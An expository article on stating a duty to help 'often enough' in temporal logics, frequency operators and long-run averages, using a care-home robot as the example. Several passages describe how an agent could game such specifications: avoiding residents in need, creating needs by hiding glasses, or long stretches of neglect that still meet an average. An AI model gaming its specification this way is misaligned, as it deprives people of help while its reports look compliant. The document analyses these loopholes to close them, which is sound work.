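# Stating and checking a duty to help often enough: frequency logics, long-run averages, discounted sums and signal robustness

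## Why is "help often enough" hard to state in ordinary temporal logic?

In moral philosophy, an imperfect duty is a duty to pursue an end, such as the welfare of others, that leaves the agent some choice of when, how and for whom to act. The usual example is beneficence, the duty to help people in need. Perfect duties leave no such choice, so a single false promise breaks the duty not to make false promises. Walking past one charity collector does not break the duty of beneficence, but a person who walks past every collector, and every neighbour in trouble, for a lifetime has failed at something, even though it may be impossible to say which refusal was the failure.

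A duty to help often enough is awkward to state precisely in temporal logics, the formal languages engineers use to specify how a machine should behave over time. A program then checks the machine, or a record of what it did, against the specification. The most common temporal logic, linear temporal logic (LTL), has operators for "always" and "eventually" but none for "often enough". Other formalisms measure behaviour over time numerically. Frequency logics count how often something holds, mean-payoff objectives take a long-run average, discounted sums give later events less weight, and signal temporal logic measures the margin by which a requirement holds or fails. Whether any of them states the duty correctly depends on what exactly the duty requires.

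### Kant's wide duty

Immanuel Kant's argument for the duty to help, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), concerns a person who considers a policy of never helping anyone. Kant grants that a world in which everyone followed this policy is conceivable, but argues that the person cannot consistently will it because they may need help themselves. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, points out that the argument rules out only the policy of never helping, which someone who declines to help on a particular day need not have adopted.

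In the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant writes that the duty to help "has in it a latitude for doing more or less". Latitude is the freedom to pass over particular occasions without doing wrong. Galvin finds two kinds in Kant's text, freedom over which act to perform (volunteering at a hospital or at a food bank) and freedom over how much to do. On Galvin's reading, failing to help on one occasion shows at most a lack of virtue, and it becomes culpable only when the agent makes a principle of it. Stricter readers, such as Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld, hold that only another duty can excuse a refusal. Even they accept that some refusals are innocent, which is enough to make the duty hard to state in ordinary temporal logic.

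The latitude to decline to help has limits. Herman (2014), in *Thinking About Imperfect Duties*, describes the common view that we may turn away from others' need "so long as we don't altogether neglect them". Some single refusals are also wrong. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (2022) describes someone who sees a person collapse and could easily call an ambulance, but chooses not to. Nobody who makes that choice can seriously claim to hold the welfare of others as an end. The same article imagines three people on separate rocks in a rising tide and a rescuer with time to save only two. The rescuer does not wrong the third, so none of the three had a right to be rescued ahead of the others. The duty is owed to people in general, and no individual can claim a particular act of help.

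From these points come five requirements, which can serve as working tests of any formal statement of the duty.

1. Latitude. Passing over one ordinary opportunity must not by itself violate the property, because Kant's law governs the agent's policy and leaves particular acts open.
2. No unlimited neglect. A record in which help stops, or grows rarer without end, must violate the property, because a policy of not helping would produce just such a record.
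3. Measurement against opportunities. The property must compare the help given with the chances to give it, because an agent that meets nobody in need for a week has neglected nobody.
4. Weight for size and urgency of need. A rescue must count for more than a small favour; Galvin remarks that a $5 cheque to Oxfam from Elon Musk would hardly count as beneficence at all.
5. Spread across people. Help must not all go to a favoured few, since, as Galvin notes, someone who is beneficent only to those he cares about has renounced the general duty.

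### What formal ethics has done with the duty so far

Several researchers have put Kantian duties into logic, and Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, comes closest to the present problem. Olson's logic tests a maxim, which is an action together with its purpose, by asking whether an agent can consistently will a world in which everybody with that purpose acts the same way. In one worked case, an agent refuses to help others in order to have time for leisure. Olson adds as background facts that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without help from someone else. If everyone followed the maxim, nobody would help the agent, so the agent would not be alive and could not will anything. From this contradiction Olson derives that the agent must help "some agent(s)", and classes this as an imperfect duty that binds "sometimes, and to some extent".

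The derived formula is weaker than that gloss because it requires only that the agent help at least one person, so one good deed satisfies it. Olson leaves quantifiers such as "few" and "most" to future work.

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) instead interpret wide duties to mean that the agent should choose, from the available actions, one that maximises the number of persons it treats as ends. This rule ranks the options within a single choice, and the ranking does not depend on the agent's past help. An agent that must always maximise also has very little latitude.

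Work on artificial agents also tends to treat helping as a separate decision on each occasion. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), a simulated rescuer with an assigned victim may come across another victim. It diverts only if the rules allow the detour, the detour improves the outcome, and the assigned rescue can still succeed before its deadline. It considers the detour only if it has not already made an extra rescue, which limits how much extra help it gives but sets no minimum.

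In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) turn beneficence into rules for an assistive-care robot called ALMI. When mealtime arrives, for instance, the robot must inform the user within ten minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case it reminds them later. The designers list these exceptions in advance, whereas an imperfect duty lets the agent decide at least some of the exceptions itself.

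None of these works measures help over time, and no published work seems to have applied a frequency logic or an average to beneficence. Engineers built such formalisms for servers, protocols and controllers, so a logic that fits beneficence badly may still suit its original purpose very well.

### A care-home robot and its record

Suppose a robot in a care home has scheduled rounds to complete. Along the way it meets residents who need something: someone has dropped a pair of glasses, or wants a chair moved. Each moment at which someone needs help and the robot could give it is an opportunity. The robot's record has a 1 for each opportunity it takes and a 0 for each one it passes over. Ten opportunities might give

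0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0

and a helping rate of 3/10, the number of opportunities taken divided by the number of all opportunities. Let the home set a target rate of 0.3. The figure is a stipulation, since Kant says that "no specific limits can be assigned" to what the duty requires.

A record like this is a trace, the sequence of states or events that a system produces. A finite trace records a run so far, while an infinite trace records a whole run that never stops. The infinite trace is a convenient idealisation for a system with no planned last step, even though real robots do stop. In the formulas below, *need* is true at every step with an opportunity to help, and *help* is true at every step where the robot helps. The string of ones and zeros keeps only the steps where *need* is true.

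A model describes all the traces that a system might produce. The simplest probabilistic model is a Markov chain, which moves between states at random with fixed probabilities. A robot that helps at each opportunity with probability 0.3, whatever it did before, can be modeled as a Markov chain with two states, "helped" and "passed over". With probability 1, its long-run helping rate is 0.3, but in any given stretch of ten opportunities there is about a 2.8% chance (0.7 to the tenth power) that it never helps.

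In a Markov decision process (MDP), a controller picks one of the actions available in the current state, and the next state is then drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the state and the action (Forejt and Krčál, 2015, *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems*). A Markov chain is the special case with one action per state. When a resident needs help, the robot might choose between helping and continuing its round. If it helps, its battery might run low with probability 0.2, and it must then spend the next step charging, when it can help nobody. A strategy is a rule that fixes the robot's choice after every possible history.

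### Stating and checking properties in LTL

LTL builds statements about traces from basic labels, the ordinary connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if", and a few operators for time.

| Formula | Reading | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| X help | next | The robot helps at the next step. |
| F help | eventually | The robot helps at least once, now or later. |
| G help | always | The robot helps at every step. |
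| alarm U help | until | An alarm keeps sounding until the robot helps, and the robot does help. |
| GF help | infinitely often | However long the run has lasted, the robot will help again. |

An LTL formula describes behaviour. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) objects that LTL cannot separate what an agent does from what it should do, and uses a deontic logic, a logic of obligation, to draw that distinction. The objection matters less here because an LTL formula can state the content of a duty, while the claim that the robot ought to satisfy it stays outside the formula.

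A property is a safety property if every violation of it is certain after some finite part of the trace. In ALMI, for example, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes of the smoke alarm sounding. Once two minutes have passed without a call, nothing the robot does can repair the violation. F help is not a safety property, because a robot that has never helped may still help later.

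Model checking means deciding from a mathematical model whether a system's possible runs satisfy a property. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020), in *"Most of" leads to undecidability*, use a finite graph of labelled states as the model and ask whether some trace through the graph satisfies the formula. Every trace satisfies the formula if no trace satisfies its negation. With a Markov chain, the checker computes the probability that a run satisfies the formula, and with an MDP it computes the highest probability that any strategy can achieve. Calinescu and colleagues applied a model checker to ALMI's rules and found a conflict. If a fallen user does not assent to a call for emergency support, one rule bars the robot from making the call for a few minutes. If the smoke alarm sounds during that time, the robot cannot obey both this rule and the fire rule.

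Monitoring does not require a full model, because a monitor checks a property against the trace observed so far. For example, a program that reads ALMI's event log can report a violation of the fire rule two minutes after an unanswered alarm.

### Where plain LTL fails

The most direct formula for a duty to help is G(need → help), which requires the robot to help at every opportunity. This is a safety property, so it is easy to check and monitor, but it turns beneficence into a perfect duty. The sample record violates it at the first entry, and helping at the next million opportunities would not undo the violation. G(emergency → help) correctly states the duty in emergencies, where a single refusal is wrong. The difficulty is stating the duty for ordinary needs, where a single refusal can be acceptable.

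An obvious way to loosen the formula is G(need → F help), a standard pattern in verification, which *Omega-Regular Robustness* (2025) reads as the property that a grant eventually follows every request. The robot may now pass over a need and help later, but nothing in the formula ties the later help to the earlier need. If the robot ignores 999 residents and picks up the glasses of the thousandth, that one act discharges all the obligations before it. Where opportunities never run out, as in the care home, the formula is equivalent to GF help. Some help must follow every need, and needs never stop arising, so help must recur for ever. Conversely, if help recurs for ever, some help follows every need.

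Pairing each need with its own act of help would close that gap, but *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) shows that LTL cannot express one-to-one matching between requests and responses, because this requires counting outstanding requests and that count has no upper limit. Such matching would not suit beneficence anyway, because every need would eventually have to receive its own help, so the robot could postpone helping but never decline.

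GF help remains, and it respects latitude because no finite series of refusals violates it. But it also permits neglect. A robot could help only at opportunities 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, doubling the interval each time. After 1,024 opportunities it has helped 11 times, a rate of about 1%. After 1,048,576 it has helped 21 times, or once in about 50,000. The rate tends to zero and the gaps grow without limit, yet the trace satisfies GF help because another act of help always lies ahead. Forejt and Krčál make the same observation about a network service that must sometimes answer queries and sometimes shut down for maintenance. A formula built with GF does not limit how often the maintenance takes place.

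The doubling robot also satisfies a conditional version. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) discusses the pattern GF p → GF q, which requires q to happen infinitely often if p does. With *need* for p and *help* for q, a robot that encounters only finitely many needs doesn't have to help infinitely often. This is a small step towards measuring help against opportunities.

GF help is also useless to a monitor. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) assigns two numbers to each formula and finite trace: the fewest further steps that could prove the formula true and the fewest that could prove it false. For GF help, both numbers are infinite for every finite trace, so a supervisor who reads ten years of records showing no help could not report a violation.

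LTL can express some counting requirements by enumeration. To state that the robot takes at least three of every ten consecutive opportunities, the formula lists the 120 ways to choose three places out of ten and requires that, at every opportunity, at least one of these patterns of help holds over the next ten. *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015) cites the general result that counting up to fixed thresholds adds nothing to what LTL can express but makes formulas exponentially shorter. The length matters in practice, since spelling out "30 of every 100" in the same way takes about 3 × 10²⁵ patterns.

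The window formula does fairly well on the tests, since long neglect violates it and a single refusal does not. But it is stricter than a long-run helping rate of 0.3. Eight refusals in a row always violate it, because a window of ten that contains them has room for only two acts of help. A robot that repeatedly passes over 70 opportunities and then takes the next 30 has a long-run rate of exactly 0.3 and breaks the window rule in every cycle. The Markov-chain robot that helps at random with probability 0.3 also breaks it eventually. A window may still be closer to the duty than a long-run rate is, because neglect can be detected while somebody can still correct it. But it requires a choice of window length, and Kant's account offers no more guidance on that than on the rate.

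LTL cannot express the long-run rate itself. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn note that LTL can express whether an event happens, but not how frequently. To compare a record with a target of 0.3, one can keep a running score that adds 7 for each opportunity taken and subtracts 3 for each one passed over. The rate is at or above target exactly when the score is zero or more, and the ten-entry record above scores 21 − 21 = 0. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) uses a score of this form to handle the frequency of one condition among the moments at which another holds. The score can rise or fall without limit, but every LTL formula has an equivalent finite automaton, which reads the trace one step at a time and whose only memory is a fixed number of states, too few to store every possible score.

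A short proof shows that no finite automaton accepts exactly those traces whose long-run helping rate is at least 0.3. Suppose one with *k* states did. It would accept the trace that repeats for ever a block of 3*k* ones followed by 7*k* zeros, because the rate never drops below 0.3. With only *k* states, it must revisit a state while reading the 7*k* zeros, so some stretch of the zeros takes it round a loop. We can insert extra copies of that stretch into every block until the zeros have at least doubled. The automaton then goes round the loop more times but leaves each block in the same state as before. Acceptance depends on which states recur for ever, and the extra copies do not change that, so the automaton accepts the new trace too. But each block now holds 3*k* ones and at least 14*k* zeros, so the rate at the end of each block is at most 3/17, or about 0.18, and the automaton should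 have rejected the trace.

*Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) proves that no finite automaton can recognise even the set of traces whose average settles at some value, whatever that value is. Adding a stack, a simple form of unlimited memory, does not help.

LTL also falls short on the tests for size and spread. With a separate label for each resident, it can require that the robot help Anna infinitely often and Ben infinitely often, but not that Ben receive a fair share over the long run. It can single out urgent needs by label, but it cannot add up small favours and weigh them against a rescue. *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (2020) explains that frequency LTL adds the missing proportion by relaxing "always" to "sufficiently often", which means at no less than a given fraction of positions.

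## How does frequency LTL state a minimum rate of helping?

Researchers have defined several frequency operators, which differ in where the counted stretch of the trace ends and which positions in it count. Both choices affect what the care-home robot may do. We first assume that the trace contains only opportunities to help, like the string of ones and zeros above, so the fraction of positions with help is the robot's helping rate.

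### The frequency until

Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2012), in *Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic*, wanted to state requirements such as that a real-time system must meet its deadlines in at least 95% of cases. They did so by relaxing the until operator, φ U ψ, which in LTL requires φ at every position before the one where ψ holds. In frequency LTL (fLTL), the operator carries a number c between 0 and 1. A trace satisfies φ U^c ψ if it has a position n, counting from 0, such that

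- ψ holds at n, and
- φ holds at no fewer than c × n of the n positions before it.

With c = 1 this is the ordinary until.

Suppose a supervisor reviews the robot from time to time, and the label *review* marks those steps. The formula help U^0.3 review then reads: "at some review, the robot has helped on at least 30% of the steps before it." The trouble lies in the word "some". *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* gives an example trace which, translated into the robot's terms and with a required fraction of one half, looks like this:

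| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | no help | review | help | help | review | review | no help |
| Earlier steps with help | | 0 of 1 | | | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 | |

The trace satisfies help U^0.5 review because the definition needs only one review by which the robot has helped often enough, and the review at step 4 qualifies. The formula holds even though the robot falls short at the reviews in steps 1 and 5 and never helps after step 3. Every trace that starts with a review also satisfies the formula, because no steps come before step 0 and so no help is required.

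Bollig and colleagues mention a variant that considers only the first position where ψ holds. The example trace would fail it, with 0 of 1 at step 1, but a robot that helped often enough before its first review could stop helping afterwards. They also suggest studying a version without credit, in which φ may fail at a position only if it has held often enough before. The robot would have to help often enough before each refusal, so it could not refuse its first opportunity to help.

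The formula ¬(¬help U^0.7 review) is a better repair. It is false if the robot failed to help in 70% or more of the steps before some review, so it requires a helping rate above 30% at every review. Bollig and colleagues use this kind of double negation to define the "release" operator of their logic. A trace without reviews satisfies the formula trivially, so a specification should add GF review.

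Another possibility is G(help U^0.3 review). From every step, there must be some review, now or later, such that the robot helps on at least 30% of the steps in between. If the reviews are some way apart, a robot that stops helping violates the formula, and so does the doubling robot, because its single acts of help are too far apart to reach 30%. This formula comes closer to the duty than the bare until does, but it lets the robot refuse now and sets no limit on how long it may take to make up for that.

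### A minimum over the whole run

Forejt and Krčál define a frequency operator that needs no endpoint. Their formula G^p φ holds if the fraction of the first n positions that satisfy φ has a lower limit of at least p as n grows without bound. This means that for any level below p, the fraction must eventually stay above that level. For the robot, G^0.3 help means that in the long run, the robot helps on at least 30% of its opportunities.

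No LTL formula can express this property. The doubling robot violates it, as does any robot that helps for a while and then stops. Like GF help, it allows latitude. It also allows the gaps between acts of help to grow without limit, provided they grow slowly enough compared with the length of the record.

Plain G is still needed alongside G^p. A robot that helps at every opportunity except the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th and so on has a long-run rate of 1 and satisfies G^1 help, although it refuses infinitely often. These refusals hardly matter for ordinary needs, but for emergencies the specification should include G(emergency → help).

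### Looking back from each position

Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn's operators count past positions on finite traces. Their "past majority" operator PM φ holds at a position if φ held in at least half of the earlier positions. The percentage operator replaces half with any threshold, so P≥30% help means that the robot has so far helped on at least 30% of its opportunities. In *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events*, Antonelli, Buda and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the frequency until, which evaluates a stretch of the future that may end at any suitable position.

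A percentage formula is evaluated at a single position, so another operator must specify where it has to hold. Using G gives G P≥30% help, which requires that, at every moment, the robot has helped on at least 30% of its opportunities so far. This holds at position 0, where the past is empty. At position 1, the past contains one opportunity. If the robot passed it up, its rate is 0 out of 1, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. This one refusal breaks the formula, just as it would break G(need → help).

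The sample record 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 has an overall rate of exactly 0.3, but its running rate falls below the threshold after the first, fourth, seventh and eighth entries. The record 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 contains the same number of helpful acts, and its running rate never falls below the threshold. A robot that helps as rarely as the formula permits must help on its first, fourth, seventh and eleventh opportunities, though nothing in Kant's account singles out those occasions.

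A grace period removes the worst of this problem. Let *settled* be a label that becomes true after twenty opportunities. The formula G(settled → P≥30% help) then permits refusals at the start but remains strict afterwards. If a robot has helped on 6 of its first 20 opportunities and declines the next one, its rate drops to 6 out of 21, about 0.286, which permanently violates the formula. This result is defensible, since the refusal violates the formula only in combination with the fourteen earlier ones. But it means that an agent close to the threshold must help at the next opportunity, however small the need.

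Judging the robot once, at the end, avoids the problem. On a finite trace, LTL can label the last position *end* because it is the only one with no next step. F(end ∧ P≥30% help) then means that when the record closes, the robot has helped on at least 30% of its opportunities. Only one position satisfies *end*, so there is no favourable moment to choose. Without *end*, every trace would satisfy the formula, because the empty past at position 0 does. The operator counts only positions strictly before the current one, so it would leave out the last entry of the sample record (giving 3 of 9) unless the record closes with an extra step that contains no opportunity. The formula also has the practical advantage of belonging to a restricted logic, with percentages permitted under "eventually" but not under "always", in which Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn can decide whether a formula has a satisfying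 trace.

### The steps at which nobody needs anything

So far every position has been an opportunity to help, but a real log also contains steps at which the robot walks down an empty corridor. If residents need something at 10 steps of a 100-step log, and the robot helps at the next step in 2 of those cases, its helping rate is 0.2, which is below the home's target.

The robot helps in 2 of the 100 steps. This rate doesn't measure neglect, because a robot that met all ten needs would help in only 10 of the 100 steps and would still violate G^0.3 help. The obvious correction is to make need a condition in the formula, need → X help, which means "if someone needs help now, the robot helps at the next step". Forejt and Krčál use the same form in G^0.95(q → X r).

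The correction fails because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. In the log, need → X help holds at 92 of the 100 steps: the 90 without a need and the 2 where help followed. If this pattern repeats forever, the robot satisfies G^0.9(need → X help) with a helping rate of only 0.2. A robot that never helped would also satisfy it, because need → X help would still hold at 90 of every 100 steps.

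Verification engineers call this kind of empty success vacuity. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) defines the simplest case, antecedent failure, in which the condition of an "if" statement never becomes true anywhere in the model. One way to detect vacuity is to replace the required response with "false" and check the formula again. If the formula still holds, the response made no difference. The same substitution works for frequencies. In the robot's log, need → false holds at 90 steps, so help accounts for only 2 of the 92 successes.

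Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. If needs arise at a fraction d of all steps and the robot's helping rate is h, the "if" formula holds at a fraction

1 − d(1 − h)

of steps. With d = 0.1, a helping rate of 0.3 corresponds to a threshold of 0.93. Should the residents become healthier, so that d falls to 0.05, a robot that never helps scores 0.95 and passes. If a winter illness raises d to 0.2, the same threshold demands a helping rate of 0.65. The designer would have to know in advance how often people will need help, and the standard would shift whenever that changed.

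### Conditional frequency

The remedy is to count only the steps at which somebody needs help. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* introduces an operator for this, as part of probabilistic frequency temporal logic (PFTL). On a finite interval, Q≥q⟨φ | ψ⟩ holds if

(number of positions where φ and ψ both hold) ÷ (number of positions where ψ holds) ≥ q.

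On an unbounded interval, the lower limit of this ratio must be at least q. The formula Q≥0.3⟨X help | need⟩ requires the robot to help at the next step after at least 30% of the steps at which someone needs help. In the log, the robot helps after 2 of 10 such steps, so it fails, and adding a thousand steps in empty corridors would not change the result. Of the operators discussed here, this is the only one that meets the requirement to measure help against opportunities without first deleting all the other steps from the trace.

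Researchers in process mining, the analysis of event logs from organisations, developed the same measure independently. *Detection of statistically significant differences between process variants through declarative rules* (2021) distinguishes a rule's "support", the fraction of all events at which both its trigger and its target hold, from its "confidence", the fraction of events satisfying the trigger at which the target also holds. The robot's log has a support of 0.02 and a confidence of 0.2.

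When nobody has needed anything, the denominator is zero and the result has to be set by convention. PFTL counts the formula as true. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes a fulfilment ratio and a violation ratio that are both 0 in this case. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) has a separate verdict, "vacuous satisfaction", for a rule whose trigger never occurred. For beneficence, a fulfilment ratio of 0 would mislead a home that compared it with its target, since the robot has done nothing wrong. "True" is correct but doesn't show that nobody needed help. The separate verdict is the most useful to a supervisor, who would want to know that the robot has not yet been tested.

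A related difficulty is that conditional frequency respects latitude only where opportunities to help are plentiful. If needs stop arising, the ratio stays fixed at the value set by earlier conduct. A robot that encounters only one need in its whole working life and doesn't help has a rate of 0 out of 1, so a single ordinary refusal violates the formula. If needs had kept arising, the same refusal would have made no difference in the long run.

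The result can also depend on how one reads "in the long run". PFTL has a "stable" semantics as well, under which the ratio must meet the threshold at every moment from some point onwards. Suppose the robot refuses its first opportunity and then repeats a cycle of three helps and seven refusals. After k cycles its rate is 3k out of 10k + 1, which is always slightly below the threshold of 0.3 but tends to it. The robot therefore satisfies the formula under the limit semantics and violates it under the stable one. One extra act of help at any later time would make up for the first refusal and satisfy both. Under the stable reading, then, an agent can still have to make up for a refusal however long ago it happened, which is harder to reconcile with a duty that leaves the agent free to decline.

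PFTL can also attach a probability to the whole requirement, which matters because an average over possible runs can hide neglect in some of them. For example, a robot might decide at random on its first day either to help always (probability 0.3) or never to help (probability 0.7). Its expected helping rate is 0.3, yet in 70% of runs nobody ever receives help. The robot would meet a minimum rate of 0.3 stated with an older operator, the steady-state operator of continuous stochastic logic, which bounds the expected rate in such a case. It violates the PFTL formula that requires Q≥0.3⟨X help | need⟩ with probability 1, because the rate must then be high enough within almost every run.

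Conditional frequency can partly ensure that help is spread across people. If each resident's needs have a separate label, the home can require Q≥0.3⟨X help | need of Anna⟩, the same for Ben, and so on, which prevents the robot from giving all its help to one resident. But requiring 0.3 for everyone gives each resident something close to an individual claim, whereas the duty is owed to people in general. A lower minimum for each person, such as 0.1, combined with 0.3 overall, would leave the robot more choice.

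Size and urgency are harder to express. The home can sort needs into classes and set a higher rate for the serious ones, but every need within a class counts as one, so the formula can't let a difficult rescue offset several small refusals. That would require giving the steps numbers of different sizes.

### Who counts as in need, and who never meets them

All of these formulas take the label *need* as given. In the usual models, a labelling function assigns labels to states, and Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, notes that a temporal-logic specification can refer to what happens in the model only through those labels. If the robot's own sensors supply the label, the helping rate depends on what they register. In the earlier log, the robot met two of ten needs. Sensor errors could let it pass without meeting any of the eight needs it ignored. If the sensors missed four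 of those eight, the log would show 2 needs met out of 6, a rate of 0.33. If they instead registered two additional trivial needs and the robot met both, the log would show 4 out of 12, which is also 0.33.

The label's definition must also specify when the robot *could* have helped. If steps spent charging do not count as opportunities, a robot can charge at every mealtime, its busiest hour, without lowering its rate. Counting those steps would lower the robot's rate even when it lacked the charge to help. A reasonable rule would excuse the robot when its battery runs low unexpectedly and count the need when it could have charged earlier, but applying this rule requires knowing what else the robot could have done, and the trace records only what happened.

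Even with an accurate label, a robot can keep its helping rate high, or undefined, by staying away from people who might need something. Bacchiani studies this possibility in reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. In one example, an agent must cross a frozen lake to a goal without falling into a hole, and if it steps on a square called *act*, it must later visit a square called *reset*. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves and satisfy the specification with certainty. One steps on *act* and then visits *reset*, while the other avoids *act*, so the obligation never arises. Both routes have the same probability of satisfaction and earn the same reward, which are the usual measures.

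To tell them apart, Bacchiani asks whether a successful run would still satisfy the specification if *reset* were impossible. The clause's vacuity score is the share of successful runs that would. A high score does not prove avoidance, because the environment may provide no chance to trigger the clause. Bacchiani therefore compares the score with the lowest one that any sufficiently successful policy could achieve. In the care home, a high score would mean little if the corridors were empty on every route, but it would be suspicious if other routes, just as good for the robot's scheduled work, led past residents in need.

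In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant treats this kind of avoidance as a failing. He writes that we have a duty to seek out the places where the poor are found, and not to shun sickrooms or debtors' prisons. A conditional frequency cannot state that duty, because it applies only once somebody's need is within reach. The specification needs another clause about where the robot goes, such as G^0.2 ward, which requires it to spend at least a fifth of its steps on the wards. A minimum frequency for *need* itself would be a poor substitute, because it would count against the robot whenever the residents were well. The robot could also satisfy it by creating needs, for example by hiding the residents' glasses.

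## What does a long-run average of help guarantee?

Frequency formulas count each need only as met or unmet, so a resident's dropped glasses count as much as their wish for company on a trip to hospital. A mean-payoff objective assigns a number, called a payoff or weight, to each step of an infinite trace and sets a minimum for the long-run average of these numbers. The payoffs can reflect how large a benefit was and who received it. But a long-run average guarantees little about any particular stretch of the trace, so engineers have also developed stricter conditions.

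### Lower and upper averages

Suppose the steps of a trace have payoffs r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. After n steps, the running average is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n.

If this average settles towards one value as n grows, that value is the mean payoff, but it may never settle. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) considers an agent with only two actions, worth 0 and 1. The running average is the fraction of the time it has chosen the second action, and the agent can choose so that this fraction keeps rising and falling without settling. Mean payoff therefore has two versions, and *The Complexity of Mean-Payoff Automaton Expression* (Velner, 2011) defines both.

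- The lower average is the highest value such that the running average eventually stays above every level below it.
- The upper average is the lowest value such that the running average eventually stays below every level above it.

Forejt and Krčál's operator G^p sets a minimum for the lower average in the special case where a position has payoff 1 if the formula holds there and 0 otherwise.

Papers define "mean payoff" differently. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) uses the lower average, while *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) uses the upper one. A duty to help needs the lower average. If a robot alternates between blocks of help and blocks of neglect, each ten times as long as the one before, its running average swings forever between about 0.91 and 0.09. Its upper average meets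 a target of 0.9, even though the robot keeps returning to a record of one opportunity taken in eleven. The usual definitions coincide for an agent whose choices depend only on the current state, as Grand-Clément and colleagues note.

Steps at which nobody needs anything raise the same problem as before. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Otop (2016), in *Nested Weighted Limit-Average Automata of Bounded Width*, allow "silent" steps, which the average leaves out, so it can cover only chosen events, such as opportunities to help. If needs stop arising, there are only finitely many payoffs to average. By the paper's conventions, the trace then has an infinite value, so it would meet any minimum target, whatever the robot did while there were needs.

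Payoffs also offer a simpler solution. Let the robot score 0.7 for helping, −0.3 for refusing and 0 when nobody needs help, and require a lower average of at least 0. If needs arise at a fraction d of all steps and the helping rate is h, the average is

d × (0.7h − 0.3(1 − h)) = d(h − 0.3).

This average is negative exactly when the helping rate is below 0.3, whether the residents are healthy or ill. Its threshold does not have to change with d, unlike the threshold for need → X help. The test fails only if needs become so rare that d is zero in the long run, because then even a robot that never helps has an average of 0.

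### A finite past counts for nothing

Changing any finite part of a trace leaves both averages unchanged, a property called prefix independence. The first k payoffs add up to a fixed total, which tends to zero when divided by n as n grows. A robot that refuses everyone for ten years and then helps at three of every ten opportunities forever has a lower average of exactly 0.3, while one that helps everyone for ten years and then stops has an average of 0. Najib points out that writing "eventually" or "always" in front of a mean-payoff bound adds nothing, because the average is the same from every point of the trace.

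A long-run average target leaves the agent complete latitude over when to help, since no finite series of refusals can violate it, and it lets the agent reform. But it guarantees nothing to the residents who live in the home during the ten bad years, and every resident's stay is finite. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, observes that an average does not depend on whether rewards come early or late, which may be acceptable over a finite lifetime but can be catastrophic over an infinite one.

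Early refusals have a much greater effect on the running average of a finite record than on the long-run average. If the robot refuses everyone for ten years and then helps at a rate of 0.4, with equally many opportunities each year, its running average takes another thirty years to reach 0.3.

### Neglect that grows without bound

Prefix independence excuses neglect at the start of a run. A mean-payoff target also permits neglect that keeps coming back and lasts longer each time. In one of Hutter's examples, blocks of ones and zeros alternate, and each block is twice as long as the one before. Read as a record of help, it begins like this:

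| Block | Length | Opportunities so far | Taken so far | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Neglect | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Help | 4 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Neglect | 8 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Help | 16 | 31 | 21 | 0.68 |
| Neglect | 32 | 63 | 21 | 0.33 |
| Help | 64 | 127 | 85 | 0.67 |
| Neglect | 128 | 255 | 85 | 0.33 |

At the end of every block of neglect, the robot has taken exactly one third of its opportunities to help. At the end of the blocks of help, the running average tends to two thirds. The lower average is therefore 1/3 and the upper average 2/3, so the robot meets a target of 0.3 whichever average is used. It also satisfies G P≥30% help, because its running average never drops below a third. Yet its tenth block of neglect lasts 524,288 opportunities, which is more than fourteen years at a hundred opportunities a day.

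Requiring the average to settle would not prevent this. Hutter also gives a sequence whose blocks have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Its average settles at 1/2, but its periods of neglect still grow without limit.

This happens because an average measures neglect relative to the length of the record. If the robot has helped in a fraction h of n opportunities, it can refuse the next (h/0.3 − 1) × n before its running average falls to 0.3. With h = 0.5, that is two thirds of n, so the robot can stop helping for two years after three years of service, or for twenty years after thirty.

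### Benefits of different sizes

Suppose picking up a pair of glasses is worth 1 and accompanying a resident to hospital is worth 60. The simplest scheme gives the robot the value of each benefit it provides and 0 for each refusal, whether it refuses to pick up the glasses or to make the hospital trip. A robot that makes one hospital trip in every 200 opportunities and refuses the other 199 times then averages 60/200 = 0.3.

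A better scheme also weights the refusals. For a need of size w, the robot scores 0.7w if it helps and −0.3w if it refuses, and its average score must be at least 0. As long as needs keep arising at a steady rate, this requires the robot to meet at least 30% of the total need, measured by size. Helping with a hospital trip scores 42, which offsets 140 refusals to pick something up. Refusing the trip scores −18, which the robot can offset by picking something up 26 times.

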